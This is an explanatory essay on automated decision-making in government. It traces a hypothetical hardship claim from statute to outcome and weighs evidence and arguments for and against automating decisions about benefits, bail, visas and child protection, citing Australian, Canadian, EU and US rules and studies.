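# Whether AI can responsibly automate government decisions

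## How an automated government decision is made

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software by public agencies to make, or help make, decisions that apply the law to particular people. Agencies use it to calculate benefit payments, process visa applications and select people for investigation. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. In Australia, an advisory body called the Administrative Review Council drew up principles for it in 2004, and a group of agencies turned them into a practical guide in 2007. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, published the current edition, *Automated Decision Making*, in 2025. It covers systems ranging from programs that apply a payment formula in an Act to models that make predictions from data.

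### One claim, from statute to outcome

Suppose a legislature passes a statute that grants a hardship allowance to any resident whose household earns less than $500 a week. The agency "may" also pay a household above the limit if a refusal would cause serious hardship. Ruth, a hypothetical claimant, cleans a hospital at night. She lives alone, earns $460 a week and applies online.

By then other people have made most of the choices that will settle her claim. The legislature chose the limit, the exception and the word "may". In Australia it must also choose whether to let software decide. A system that makes an administrative decision needs express authority in legislation, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), which advises officials who commission new laws. Even at this stage, the limit may shut out people who need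 the money, or the agency may run a system that no Act authorises.

Next, a team in the agency turns the statute into something a computer can run. If the team uses fixed rules, lawyers and analysts write them out, such as "if the household's income for the week is below $500, approve." The programmer then has to decide how to count a week's income. Ruth's employer pays her $920 every two weeks. The statute counts what a household earns in a week, which for Ruth is $460. If the programmer instead counts what arrives in the bank that week, Ruth has $920 one week and nothing the next, and the program can refuse a claim that the law grants. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to keep such rules close to the structure of the Act and to label each one with the section it comes from, so that someone can check the rules against the Act and find the right one when the Act changes.

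The team might instead train a statistical model on old files. Someone then has to choose a prediction target, which is what the model estimates for each new case. Say the agency wants to find claimants with undeclared earnings. Its files show undeclared earnings only where an official investigated and found them. If officials used to investigate cleaners more often than accountants, a model trained on those files may rate cleaners as the greater risk, even if they are no more likely to have undeclared earnings. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) warns that rules learned from past data can reproduce past inequalities in this way.

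The program also needs facts about Ruth. She types in some, and the agency takes others from tax, payroll and housing records and joins them to her name, a step known as data matching. The agency's data staff choose which records to trust. A housing file from three years ago may still list a former partner at her address, and his wages would push her household over the limit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman singles out fields that a system fills in from earlier records, because an outdated entry can enter the decision without any officer examining it. Even accurate records can mislead if two agencies mean different things by "income" or "spouse".

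A system that applies fixed rules then produces an approval or a refusal, and perhaps an amount. A predictive model usually produces a score. The statute doesn't say what score should have consequences, so a manager has to choose a cut-off. Lowering it helps the agency find more undeclared income, but also leads it to question more honest claimants.

Depending on how the agency has arranged the work, the program may issue the refusal itself, or an official may open Ruth's file, see "income $920, over limit", and decide. If the screen does not show the payslip, the official has little reason to suspect a mistake. If it offers no way to record serious hardship, the exception in the statute is unlikely to be applied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that the system tell officials explicitly when the final judgement is theirs, and that it record their reasons.

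Finally the agency sends Ruth a letter, and somebody chose its wording too. She can spot the mistake and send in her payslips if the letter says "Your income of $920 a week exceeds the limit", but not if it says only "you are not eligible". People may not even know that software played a part. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that visa applicants in Canada who face a refusal or a long delay often can't find out whether automated sorting was used in their case. If Ruth does complain, an official may override the refusal, replacing the system's output with a different decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) asks those commissioning a law whether the person can then have the replacement decision reviewed on its merits. If nobody has settled how Ruth can appeal, or she never finds out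 that she can, the mistake will stand even though a payslip could have corrected it.

### Kinds of software and the roles agencies give them

Ruth's refusal did not require artificial intelligence. Fixed rules are chains of "if this, then that" which people write by hand, and some specialists would not count them as AI, as the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* explains. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.) A model trained on past cases gets its rules from statistical patterns in those cases. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text and generates new text, such as a summary of a file, a draft letter or an answer to a question.

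These kinds of software differ in how far anyone can check them. An expert can read fixed rules line by line, though a benefits system may contain thousands of them, and their combined effect can be too complex for any one person to follow. Experts can also inspect a simple learned model, such as a regression that attaches a weight to each fact about a case. With a more complex model, they mostly have to feed in cases and observe the outputs. Language models add further difficulty because an agency usually buys one from an outside company that controls its training, and the explanation the model generates may not match the actual basis of its output. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of MyCity, a New York City chatbot for business owners, which by 2024 had wrongly told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. MyCity gave advice and did not decide cases, but language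 models can do more once developers connect them to other systems. Estonia, for example, is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, so that it can query state databases to handle a citizen's request.

More complex software has not consistently led to worse failures. Rystrøm and colleagues point to the benefit-eligibility systems of Florida, Texas and California, which typically failed because people had coded the rules wrongly or distorted the policy in coding it. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, relied on simple arithmetic.

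The role an agency gives software is separate from the kind of software it uses. In an automated decision, software determines the outcome, even if an official's name is on it. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, describes a tool that approves the eligibility part of the most routine applications to extend a visit. An officer still runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. In decision support, software gives an official a score, summary or recommendation before the official decides. Canadian visa officers use a processing tool named Chinook in this way. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* cautions that a decision may be legally unreasonable if the tool gave the officer a truncated view of the application. In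 case selection, software picks whom officials will review or investigate but does not decide the case. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a model that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, to help officials choose which families to investigate.

Some systems have more than one role. Allegheny's tool is partly decision support, because staff can weigh the score it gives them. The Canadian tool for visitors also sorts applications. Those it does not approve go to an officer, and IRCC states that the tool never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. It combines rules written by officers with rules that machine learning produced from past files.

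An official's involvement does not show that the official made the decision. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment payments must attend appointments and look for work, and can lose their payments if they repeatedly fail to. Until 2022 the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment once they found persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. In April that year Parliament changed "must" to "may", so that officials also had to consider whether a penalty suited the person's circumstances, but nobody changed the software. When an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment at once, before anyone had considered the person's circumstances. The law treated the computer's decisions as decisions of the department's head. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*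 (2025) reports that the system cancelled 964 people's payments this way before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024, and finds the cancellations unlawful. The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment meant.

### Discretion and the front-line official

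The word "may" gave those officials discretion, which is the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes based on the individual case. Statutes can also create discretion by requiring officials to judge whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or what the public interest requires. Two officials can agree on every fact and still reach different decisions, because each has to decide how much weight the facts deserve. The Administrative Review Council said in 2004 that software should generally make decisions outright only where no discretion is involved. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises against automating one without independent legal advice.

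Discretion also creates problems, and the political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of them in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who apply policy to people face to face, and argued that their daily decisions and routines effectively become the public policy, whatever the legislature wrote. They face what he called an essential paradox. They ought to treat everyone alike, which calls for applying rules consistently, but they also ought to respond to the person in front of them, which calls for departures from the rules. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, places the modern argument about algorithms in this dilemma, because governments want software for its consistency and critics object that it cannot adapt to an unusual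 case.

Ruth's claim shows the case for both fixed rules and official discretion. If one official grants the hardship exception to a claimant who cries at the counter and another refuses it to one who fills in the form badly, claimants have good reason to want a rule. But a strict $500 weekly income limit would exclude a woman who earns $510 and spends half of it on a sick child's travel to hospital, a result the legislature plainly meant to avoid when it added the exception.

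Lipsky recognised that heavy caseloads usually kept front-line workers from giving each person individual attention. They had to process people in bulk, and at worst they fell back on favouritism and stereotypes. A fair comparison therefore sets the software beside officials as they actually work, under those caseloads. Lipsky nonetheless wrote in 1980, when the alternative on offer was a programmed form, that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people over to machines.

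### Stakes and kinds of error

A decision is high-stakes when it can take away someone's income, liberty, care or residence, and more so when the harm is hard to reverse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide uses a similar test. A decision that could seriously harm a person needs closer scrutiny than one whose effect is brief and easily undone, and it needs a plan, made in advance, for correcting errors. Losing a payment often does lasting harm to someone with no savings, even if the agency later pays arrears. The Australian payment in the compliance case already left recipients below the poverty line, and a person whose payment was cancelled after a third penalty had to wait four weeks and apply again. In that time, a tenant can lose a home that back pay will not restore. The employment department (DEWR) now plans to consider the risk of homelessness and a person's experience of family violence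 before it cancels a payment, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the system flags or penalises who did nothing wrong. Ruth would be one if a check for households over the limit flagged her. A false negative is a case the system should have caught but missed, such as a household that earns $800 a week in cash and still draws the allowance. Which error is worse depends on the use. A benefits agency that misses a cheat loses some money, but a child protection agency that misses a child in danger may not get another chance to protect that child.

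How often each error happens depends partly on the base rate, the share of cases that really have the feature the agency is looking for. If 30 of every 1,000 claimants have undeclared earnings, the base rate is 3 per cent, and the system could flag any of the other 970 by mistake.

Some people hold that the same use of software can be responsible or harmful, depending on how an agency designs, tests and answers for it. Others hold that some judgements about people should not be automated at all, however well the software performs. The two groups disagree about whether human oversight (a person's review of a particular output at the time of use) catches errors, what testing can show, whether agencies put wrong decisions right, and what evidence the public should have before it accepts such a system.

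## The case for automating when tests and safeguards are in place

People who defend automated decisions usually start from the faults of the officials whom software would replace or assist, and few claim that software judges people well. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that government already runs on algorithms, the ones implicit in how officials and committees make decisions, and that these are arguably more complex than digital ones and easier to abuse. On this view, a flaw in the software counts as an objection only after someone has checked whether human decision-making has the same flaw. Coglianese and Lai still recommend that agencies decide case by case, and automate only where the task suits machine learning and the change would demonstrably improve on current practice.

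### Officials as the standard of comparison

The outcome of an American asylum case can depend heavily on which official decides it. TRAC, a non-profit project that analyses government data, reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that one judge in San Francisco's immigration court granted asylum in 4.8 per cent of cases and another in 97.1 per cent, over roughly six years to August 2025. In New York the rates ranged from 2.6 to 92.4 per cent. In 2007 TRAC had found a similar gap there, with one judge denying 91.6 per cent of claims and another 9.5 per cent. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag concluded in *Refugee Roulette* that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk assigns the case to an official.

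Judges aren't responsible for all of that gap. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) cautions that a judge's denial rate also reflects the applicants' nationalities, whether they have lawyers, how many are in detention and the policy in force. Consistency alone also wouldn't make the decisions right. Judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026, and a rate that high leaves them much less room to disagree, but it doesn't show that they now decide more cases correctly.

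Disability claims allow a fairer comparison because researchers have adjusted for the kinds of cases each examiner sees. In the main US disability insurance programme, examiners' approval rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points after adjustment for factors such as age and type of health problem, according to ThinkAdvisor's *RAND Analyst Some SSDI Examiners Are Easy Graders* (2012). The approval rates of examiners one standard deviation above and below the average would therefore differ by about 12 points on similar claims. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, matched applications to examiners and estimated that 23 per cent of applicants would be approved by a lenient examiner but not by a strict one. They also estimated that employment among these applicants would have been 28 percentage points higher had they not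 received benefits.

Officials can also harm people by being slow. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) compared applicants who were assigned, more or less at random, to faster or slower disability examiners. Those with slower examiners worked and earned less afterwards. Counting mistakes makes this harm easy to overlook. If Ruth, the hospital cleaner from the earlier example, waits five months for an approval and then receives her arrears, the agency's records show a correct decision.

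### What happens when officials get a score

None of this shows that software would do better, but a 2018 paper on bail by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues persuaded many people that it could. American judges must decide soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant or jail them until trial, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City arrests and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. It would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed dates. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, has since described a system in which judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

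A serious difficulty with such a comparison is that records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. If the model would release somebody the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that would have been right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed it by using the fact that cases reach New York judges fairly randomly, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, had the model choose some of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results using only defendants whose behaviour was on record. This works for people whom at least some judges release, but the researchers had to assume that defendants whom even lenient judges jail would behave like similar people who went free.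 Judges may also have reasons that are missing from the model's data, such as a defendant's job or sick parent.

No judge in the study had used the model. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received a risk-based recommendation in a random selection of bail hearings. The interim data cover about 1,900 hearings. When the judge didn't see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it about 30 per cent of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but didn't reduce mistakes. Automatically following the recommendation would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released. The Dane County tool was a simple formula using age and nine facts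 about criminal history, so the trial doesn't refute a simulation with a richer model, but it is a warning about how little a simulation can establish. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The best result for the conditional view comes from child protection. In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there that ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, similar to the one in Allegheny County. The score estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the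 family's past contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

The teams with the score investigated about as many families as those without it but chose different ones, though they did not send more investigators to the families with the highest scores. Children in the group with the score later averaged about 0.13 hospital admissions for injury, against 0.17 in the other group, a difference of 21 per cent. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some searching through old records and left them more attention for recent changes in the family.

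The fall in injuries just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The index passes it (p = 0.046), but the researchers had registered only its six components in advance. They found no significant change in how often the same children were reported again. They also estimate that harm became more equal across groups of children, but these estimates could be due to chance, and only about 170 of the children were Black. The study covers one county, where staff held group discussions and knew what the score left out.

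Still, the Colorado trial was randomised and measured outcomes that the agency's own choices did not define, which makes it stronger evidence than most public systems have. However, it is evidence for decision support, not for automating the decision. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the software decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They think it would have done worse than the teams with the score. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call two common arguments "far too optimistic": that machines decide better than awful humans, and that the two are better together. The record on bail so far mostly supports them. The Colorado trial is a counterexample to their doubts about the second argument, but another agency would have to reproduce its conditions to expect the same result.

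### Whether a right to a human decision protects people

Some laws and proposals would give people a right to have a human decide. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined four possible justifications for such a right: a human might be more accurate, a person might need a human in order to take part and hear reasons, a machine's decision might lack reasons or individual attention, and machine decisions might do wider damage to society. He concluded that none of them supports a general right.

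Huq again compares machines with human decision-makers. Officials stop people in the street without giving reasons, and higher courts often turn away appeals without explanation, so the complaint that a model gives no reasons applies to humans too. Dealing with an official can also hurt the dignity that people feel a machine slights. In a crowded welfare office, a claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. Huq thinks some people would prefer the machine. He also points to Flint, Michigan, which in 2018, under pressure from residents, dropped a model that had been very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look found far fewer. This example supports only the point about accuracy, because the model assessed pipes rather than people.

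Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, gives delay as another reason to automate. Some claimants now wait years for an official to decide, and many might prefer a quick automated answer to a perfunctory human one. For someone whose claim is clearly valid, a right to a human decision may only mean a longer wait.

Neither of them proposes to automate everything. Huq confines machine decisions to high-volume work with enough past cases to learn from, which includes welfare and bail but excludes much of what now goes to trial. He suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is calibrated if outcomes to which it gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 times in 100. Huq's right also requires the decision to respect due process, privacy and equality. A claimant could use this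 right only if somebody had measured the system's performance. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the European right to a human decision has failed to secure accuracy or protect dignity. Unlike Huq, he concludes that the law should find other ways to foster human agency.

### One model in two designs

The conditional view also assumes that whether automation is responsible depends on how the software is used, not on the software itself. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Government by Algorithm*, a survey of AI in US federal agencies, that these tools can make government more accurate and equitable if officials manage them well, but more arbitrary and opaque if they manage them badly.

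Suppose a model searches an agency's files for undeclared earnings and flags 1,000 claimants, each of whom receives $400 a week. Of these, 300 have undeclared earnings, so the model's precision is 30 per cent. In the first design, the agency asks all 1,000 for payslips and keeps paying them while it checks. The 700 with nothing undeclared each spend perhaps two hours responding, and some worry enough to lose sleep. If the other 300 are overpaid by an average of $100 a week and the check takes eight weeks, the agency overpays $240,000 during the check, some of which it can recover.

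In the second design, the agency stops all 1,000 payments for the eight weeks. The 700 people who did nothing wrong miss 5,600 weekly payments between them, worth $2.24 million. The agency withholds more than nine dollars from them for every dollar of overpayment it prevents. Both designs use the same model with the same test results, so the agency couldn't distinguish them by testing the model alone.

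The difference between the two designs is also a matter of degree. If the agency in the second design repays everyone at the end, its accounts will show no loss to the 700, though the money may come too late for some of them. If the agency shortens the stop in payments to three days, or pays an emergency advance on request, it avoids most of the harm.

The first design is mild only if people answer the letter. The letter might also say that payment will end in 14 days unless the claimant proves her income. If one in ten of the 700 has moved, is in hospital or doesn't understand the letter, 70 people will lose their income because they did not reply, and the agency might count them as frauds caught. If an official instead has to find evidence of undeclared earnings before reducing a payment, innocent people who don't reply will keep their income, but so will guilty ones, and the agency will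 recover less. The model's accuracy doesn't settle which of these losses to accept, so whoever designs the process has to choose.

A stronger safeguard is to let the software approve claims but never refuse them, as in the Canadian tool for visitors who want to extend their stay. If an agency receives 10,000 new claims a month, the program might approve 6,000 the same day and pass 4,000 to officials. Its direct mistakes are then mostly approvals of people who don't qualify, so the government bears the loss, while people with simple cases get a quick answer. But the other 4,000 claimants will wait longer than before if the agency cuts its staff too far, and officials who know that the program did not approve a claim may come to count that against it. People with irregular work or few records are likely to be over-represented in this group. The design is hard to apply to fraud detection, where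 being flagged is already a burden. The nearest equivalent would be to open checks at random and let the model close them early.

### How governments have written this view into rules

Canada made the idea an administrative rule early, in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) describes the directive as tying a sliding scale of duties to the result of a risk assessment. Before using a system, a federal department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based partly on how lasting its effects are, from brief and reversible at level I to irreversible at level IV. Departments must test for bias, tell people that they use the system, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them.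 Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. So the eight-week stop and the letter asking for payslips could be on different levels, although the model is the same. The directive, which the government revised in 2025, covers decision support and hand-written rules as well as machine learning.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. The high-risk group includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and many uses in asylum and visa work. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A public authority must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first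 uses such a system. The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these. Until then, European benefits agencies must follow data protection and administrative law but not these duties. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover the program that refused Ruth.

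Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum, sets the current rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It defines a use as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For such uses an agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop any high-impact use that falls short. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. An agency can also argue that a score was only one of several considerations, and so not a "principal basis" for the decision. The memorandum doesn't bind state governments running their own systems,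 and a later administration can replace it.

### Conditions that nobody checks and averages that hide people

The three sets of rules show that governments accept the conditional view, but not that any particular system meets its conditions. An agency can complete an impact assessment and still harm people. Karanicolas argues that risk assessment works only as well as the spirit in which an agency applies it, and that it handles predictable, easily counted harms better than harm to a particular individual. He adds that the rules seldom define "fair" or "safe" performance, so an agency may have no standard to meet. Even a clear condition can go unchecked, as happened in the Australian payment cancellations.

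Engstrom and colleagues proposed a way to check the claim: an agency would reserve a random sample of cases for officials to decide without the software, then compare the results with the rest. A gap between the two groups could reveal that the software had gone wrong, or that officials had begun to follow it too readily (automation bias). The Colorado trial did something very similar. An agency that believes its system outperforms its officials has little reason to refuse, apart from the extra work and the discomfort of treating similar people differently for the sake of a test. The agency would also have to decide beforehand what result would make it switch the system off.

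Even a sound comparison may mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose an agency has 10,000 claimants, and its officials get 10 per cent of cases wrong in every group, or 1,000 in total. A new model gets 600 wrong, and the agency announces that it has cut errors by 40 per cent. But 500 of the claimants have unusual working lives, for example as seasonal workers or foster carers, and the model gets 125 of their cases wrong, compared with 50 for officials. Their chance of a wrong decision has risen from one in ten to one in four, while errors among everyone else have halved, from 950 to 475.

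Something similar may happen when an agency removes discretion, even without machine learning. *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* (Garcia-Gomez, 2023) found that assessors' discretion helped lower-wage applicants on average, although these applicants also ran a greater risk of getting a harsh assessor. Rules could reduce the variation between applicants but not end it. They might also remove the average advantage, so an agency could report greater consistency while lower-wage applicants did worse.

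Defenders of the conditional view say the agency should measure the model's errors by group and send cases to officials for the groups where it does worse. A model's mistakes are at least regular enough to find and fix in one place, while a strict official's may stay scattered through the files. This is a good answer, but it depends on someone having thought of seasonal workers, for example, as a group and having enough of their cases to measure. Measuring errors by group will not show how the model treats a claimant whose circumstances are close to unique. Better average accuracy does not assure her of a correct decision, so she depends on an official who can still look at her case and is free to depart from the model's output.

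## The case against automating judgements about individuals

Defenders of automation see an official who is free to depart from the model's output as a safeguard against its errors. Opponents say that in some decisions the agency owes the claimant an official's judgement, so replacing it with software would wrong her even if the software made fewer mistakes. They give three arguments, based on the claimant's own circumstances, the reasons for giving agencies power, and the unfairness of judging people on predictions. These arguments have different premises and apply to different decisions, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

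### A decision on the person's own circumstances

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) uses the term individual justice for the idea that officials should decide each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. The argument's first premise is that when the law calls for a judgement about a person, the agency owes her one that considers everything relevant to her case, including things nobody foresaw. The second is that software can give weight only to what its makers foresaw or what came up often enough in past cases for a model to learn. If both are true, software alone can't give her the decision the agency owes her.

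A new rule in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, shows why rule-makers can't foresee every circumstance. The agency that runs the scheme, the NDIA, can suspend a person's plan if they don't respond to reasonable attempts to contact them. In July 2026 the government specified that "reasonable" means at least five attempts by the person's preferred means, with the first and last three to four months apart. Attempts don't count while the person is in hospital, in an institution or homeless, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A program could count the attempts and check for those exceptions. But suppose a woman has left a violent partner, moved in with her sister and thrown away the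 phone he used to track her. No exception covers her, so a program that suspended every plan after the fifth attempt would cut off her support. An official who heard about her situation from her physiotherapist could leave the plan in place, because the rule permits suspension but doesn't require it.

Ontario brought in software to curb what the province saw as over-generous welfare decisions. The software replaced caseworkers as the decision-makers, and they devised complicated workarounds to regain some of their discretion, according to a chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023).

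Officials generalise too. One who has caught several claimants lying about lost payslips will probably doubt the next claimant who reports losing them. Rules can also ignore people's circumstances even when no software is involved. Australians once qualified for what was then called the Invalid Pension by showing that they themselves had an 85 per cent incapacity for work. In the 1990s the government began to ask instead whether people with that kind of impairment could in theory do any job anywhere in the country, and to require a minimum score on an impairment table. The chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute reports that these and related changes significantly reduced the number of people who qualified.

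Opponents of automation can defend individual justice without rejecting every rule that overlooks someone's circumstances, such as that table, Ruth's $500 limit or any fixed pension age. A legislature can decide openly that a simple rule is worth some hard cases. But where it writes "may" or "serious hardship", it has decided that somebody should look at the case, and an agency that hands the question to a fixed program undoes that choice. The comparison with officials doesn't defeat this narrower argument, because the law requires a judgement whether or not officials judge well.

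An agency could also let the program decide first and send anyone who objects to an official with full discretion. This may give claimants who object in time everything that individual justice requires. Designers can also add exceptions as they find problems. In Arkansas, an app that checked disability carers' work recorded a breach if a carer left the property to run an errand or go out with the client. The state could have exempted some carers or dropped the optional features that caused trouble, as Virginia did. But the woman who threw away her phone won't object, because she won't know that the agency has suspended her plan. An official has to look at cases like hers before the loss occurs.

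Language models make the second premise harder to defend than it was in 2022. A language model given a letter from the woman's sister can connect the discarded phone with the missed calls, even though no programmer listed that situation in advance. It may not give the fact the weight the law requires, or the same weight each time, so an agency would have to test for both. But opponents can no longer argue that software can't take in unusual facts. They need either evidence that it weighs them badly or a reason why a person should weigh them anyway.

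### Why agencies have the power to decide

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron offer such a reason in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies great power over people's lives, they argue, because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly as conditions change. An agency that hands its decisions to software that its staff can't explain or easily change gives up both, which weakens its claim to that power. According to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), they also warn that agencies can change policy by adjusting a model, with no public comment, and can keep records too thin for a court to review. Calo and Citron would still have agencies use software, but only tools that strengthen the grounds for their authority.

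Australian aged care is an example of automation wasting human expertise. In November 2025 the government made a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory. It sets the level of an older person's funding from data that human assessors collect. iTnews reports that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse were given a lower level of support, and that assessors couldn't override the result. An assessor who had seen the person's decline firsthand therefore couldn't correct the funding level. The Senate has since passed a bill that would require such tools to support assessors' judgement and not replace it, but the bill had yet to pass the lower house when iTnews reported on it.

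Abiri's own argument is about legitimacy, by which he means a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. Accuracy alone doesn't produce that belief, he argues, because people also want to know who made the rules, for what reasons, and how to challenge a result. This is a claim about how people react, so it can't show that a system is wrong, since the public might accept an unjust system or reject a fair one. The argument is also compatible with a good deal of automation. Abiri thinks that where individual outputs can't feasibly be explained, published principles, short letters in plain language and a credible review process can take the place of explanations.

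Some legal scholars think existing law can handle software that only applies a policy in place of officials. Bello y Villarino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, compares testing such a system with the exams that Chinese officials once had to pass to serve the emperor. He argues that governments need a way to validate the system beforehand, guidance on when to switch to it, and a way for people to challenge what it produces. This suggests a reply to Calo and Citron, which is that the agency still has its expertise if the people who build and test the system have it. The agency may even become more flexible, since correcting a program changes every later decision at once, while retraining thousands of officials takes months.

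The reply succeeds as an argument against a ban, but only for agencies that have staff who understand the system and can change it promptly. The Australian department whose software kept cancelling payments for two years after Parliament changed the law would not qualify. Bello y Villarino also observes that this kind of state needs only to be accurate, because the policy is meant to supply the fairness. But if the legislature left part of the fairness to officials by writing "may", the software has no complete policy to apply accurately. He would let people raise facts about their case that the system had not considered. Somebody would then have to judge whether those facts mattered, which brings back much of what individual justice demands.

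### Judging people by what others did

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise institutions' use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future and decide how to treat her based on that prediction. They examined eight such uses, including pretrial release and child protection. They argue that these systems are less accurate, efficient and fair than their developers claim, and that redesigning them doesn't easily fix these problems. They also argue that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful. The case against prediction combines an objection about fairness with one about reliability, and the two need different replies.

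The fairness objection would hold even if the predictions were good. The objection is that an agency should penalise a person only for something she has done, but a model predicts her behaviour from what other people with similar records did, so an agency that penalises her on the prediction alone is penalising her for other people's conduct. Suppose a model identifies 100 benefit claimants as likely to stop looking for work, and 60 of them would stop. If the agency cuts all 100 payments now, 40 people lose money over something they were never going to do, and the other 60 lose it before they have done anything.

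Critics who question reliability argue that a prediction may be less useful than its measured accuracy suggests. The records may measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes. The people the agency deals with may have changed since it collected the data, and much of what happens to anyone depends on events that aren't in any file. Even a correct prediction doesn't settle how the agency should respond. An agency may know that a man will probably be out of work for a year without knowing whether he needs training, a bus fare or treatment for his back.

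Tools that sort unemployed people by their risk of staying unemployed do much better than random allocation, according to the chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute, but they still misclassify some people and don't identify why anyone is at risk. The chapter cites a study of the tool used in Flanders, which found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as high-risk. Whether such a mistake hurts someone depends on whether the agency then offers her voluntary training or makes her work for her benefits. The chapter also considers people who spent many years with one employer, which can make it harder to find another job. Few would object to a model using that fact if the result was extra help, but if the result was exposure to sanctions, these people would be worse off for having kept their jobs.

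Officials make predictions too, and some decisions require it. A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, and that prediction also draws on other defendants. Replacing the model with a judge therefore doesn't remove the unfairness. If it is wrong to jail people on a forecast, the fault lies in the law of bail. On reliability, the Colorado trial is evidence that scores about individuals can do good, though social workers there still made the decisions. Agencies can also let an official make the final decision. Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia let caseworkers decide how to use the jobseeker tools, while the chapter found that Australian caseworkers had little scope to change the group in which the tool first placed someone.

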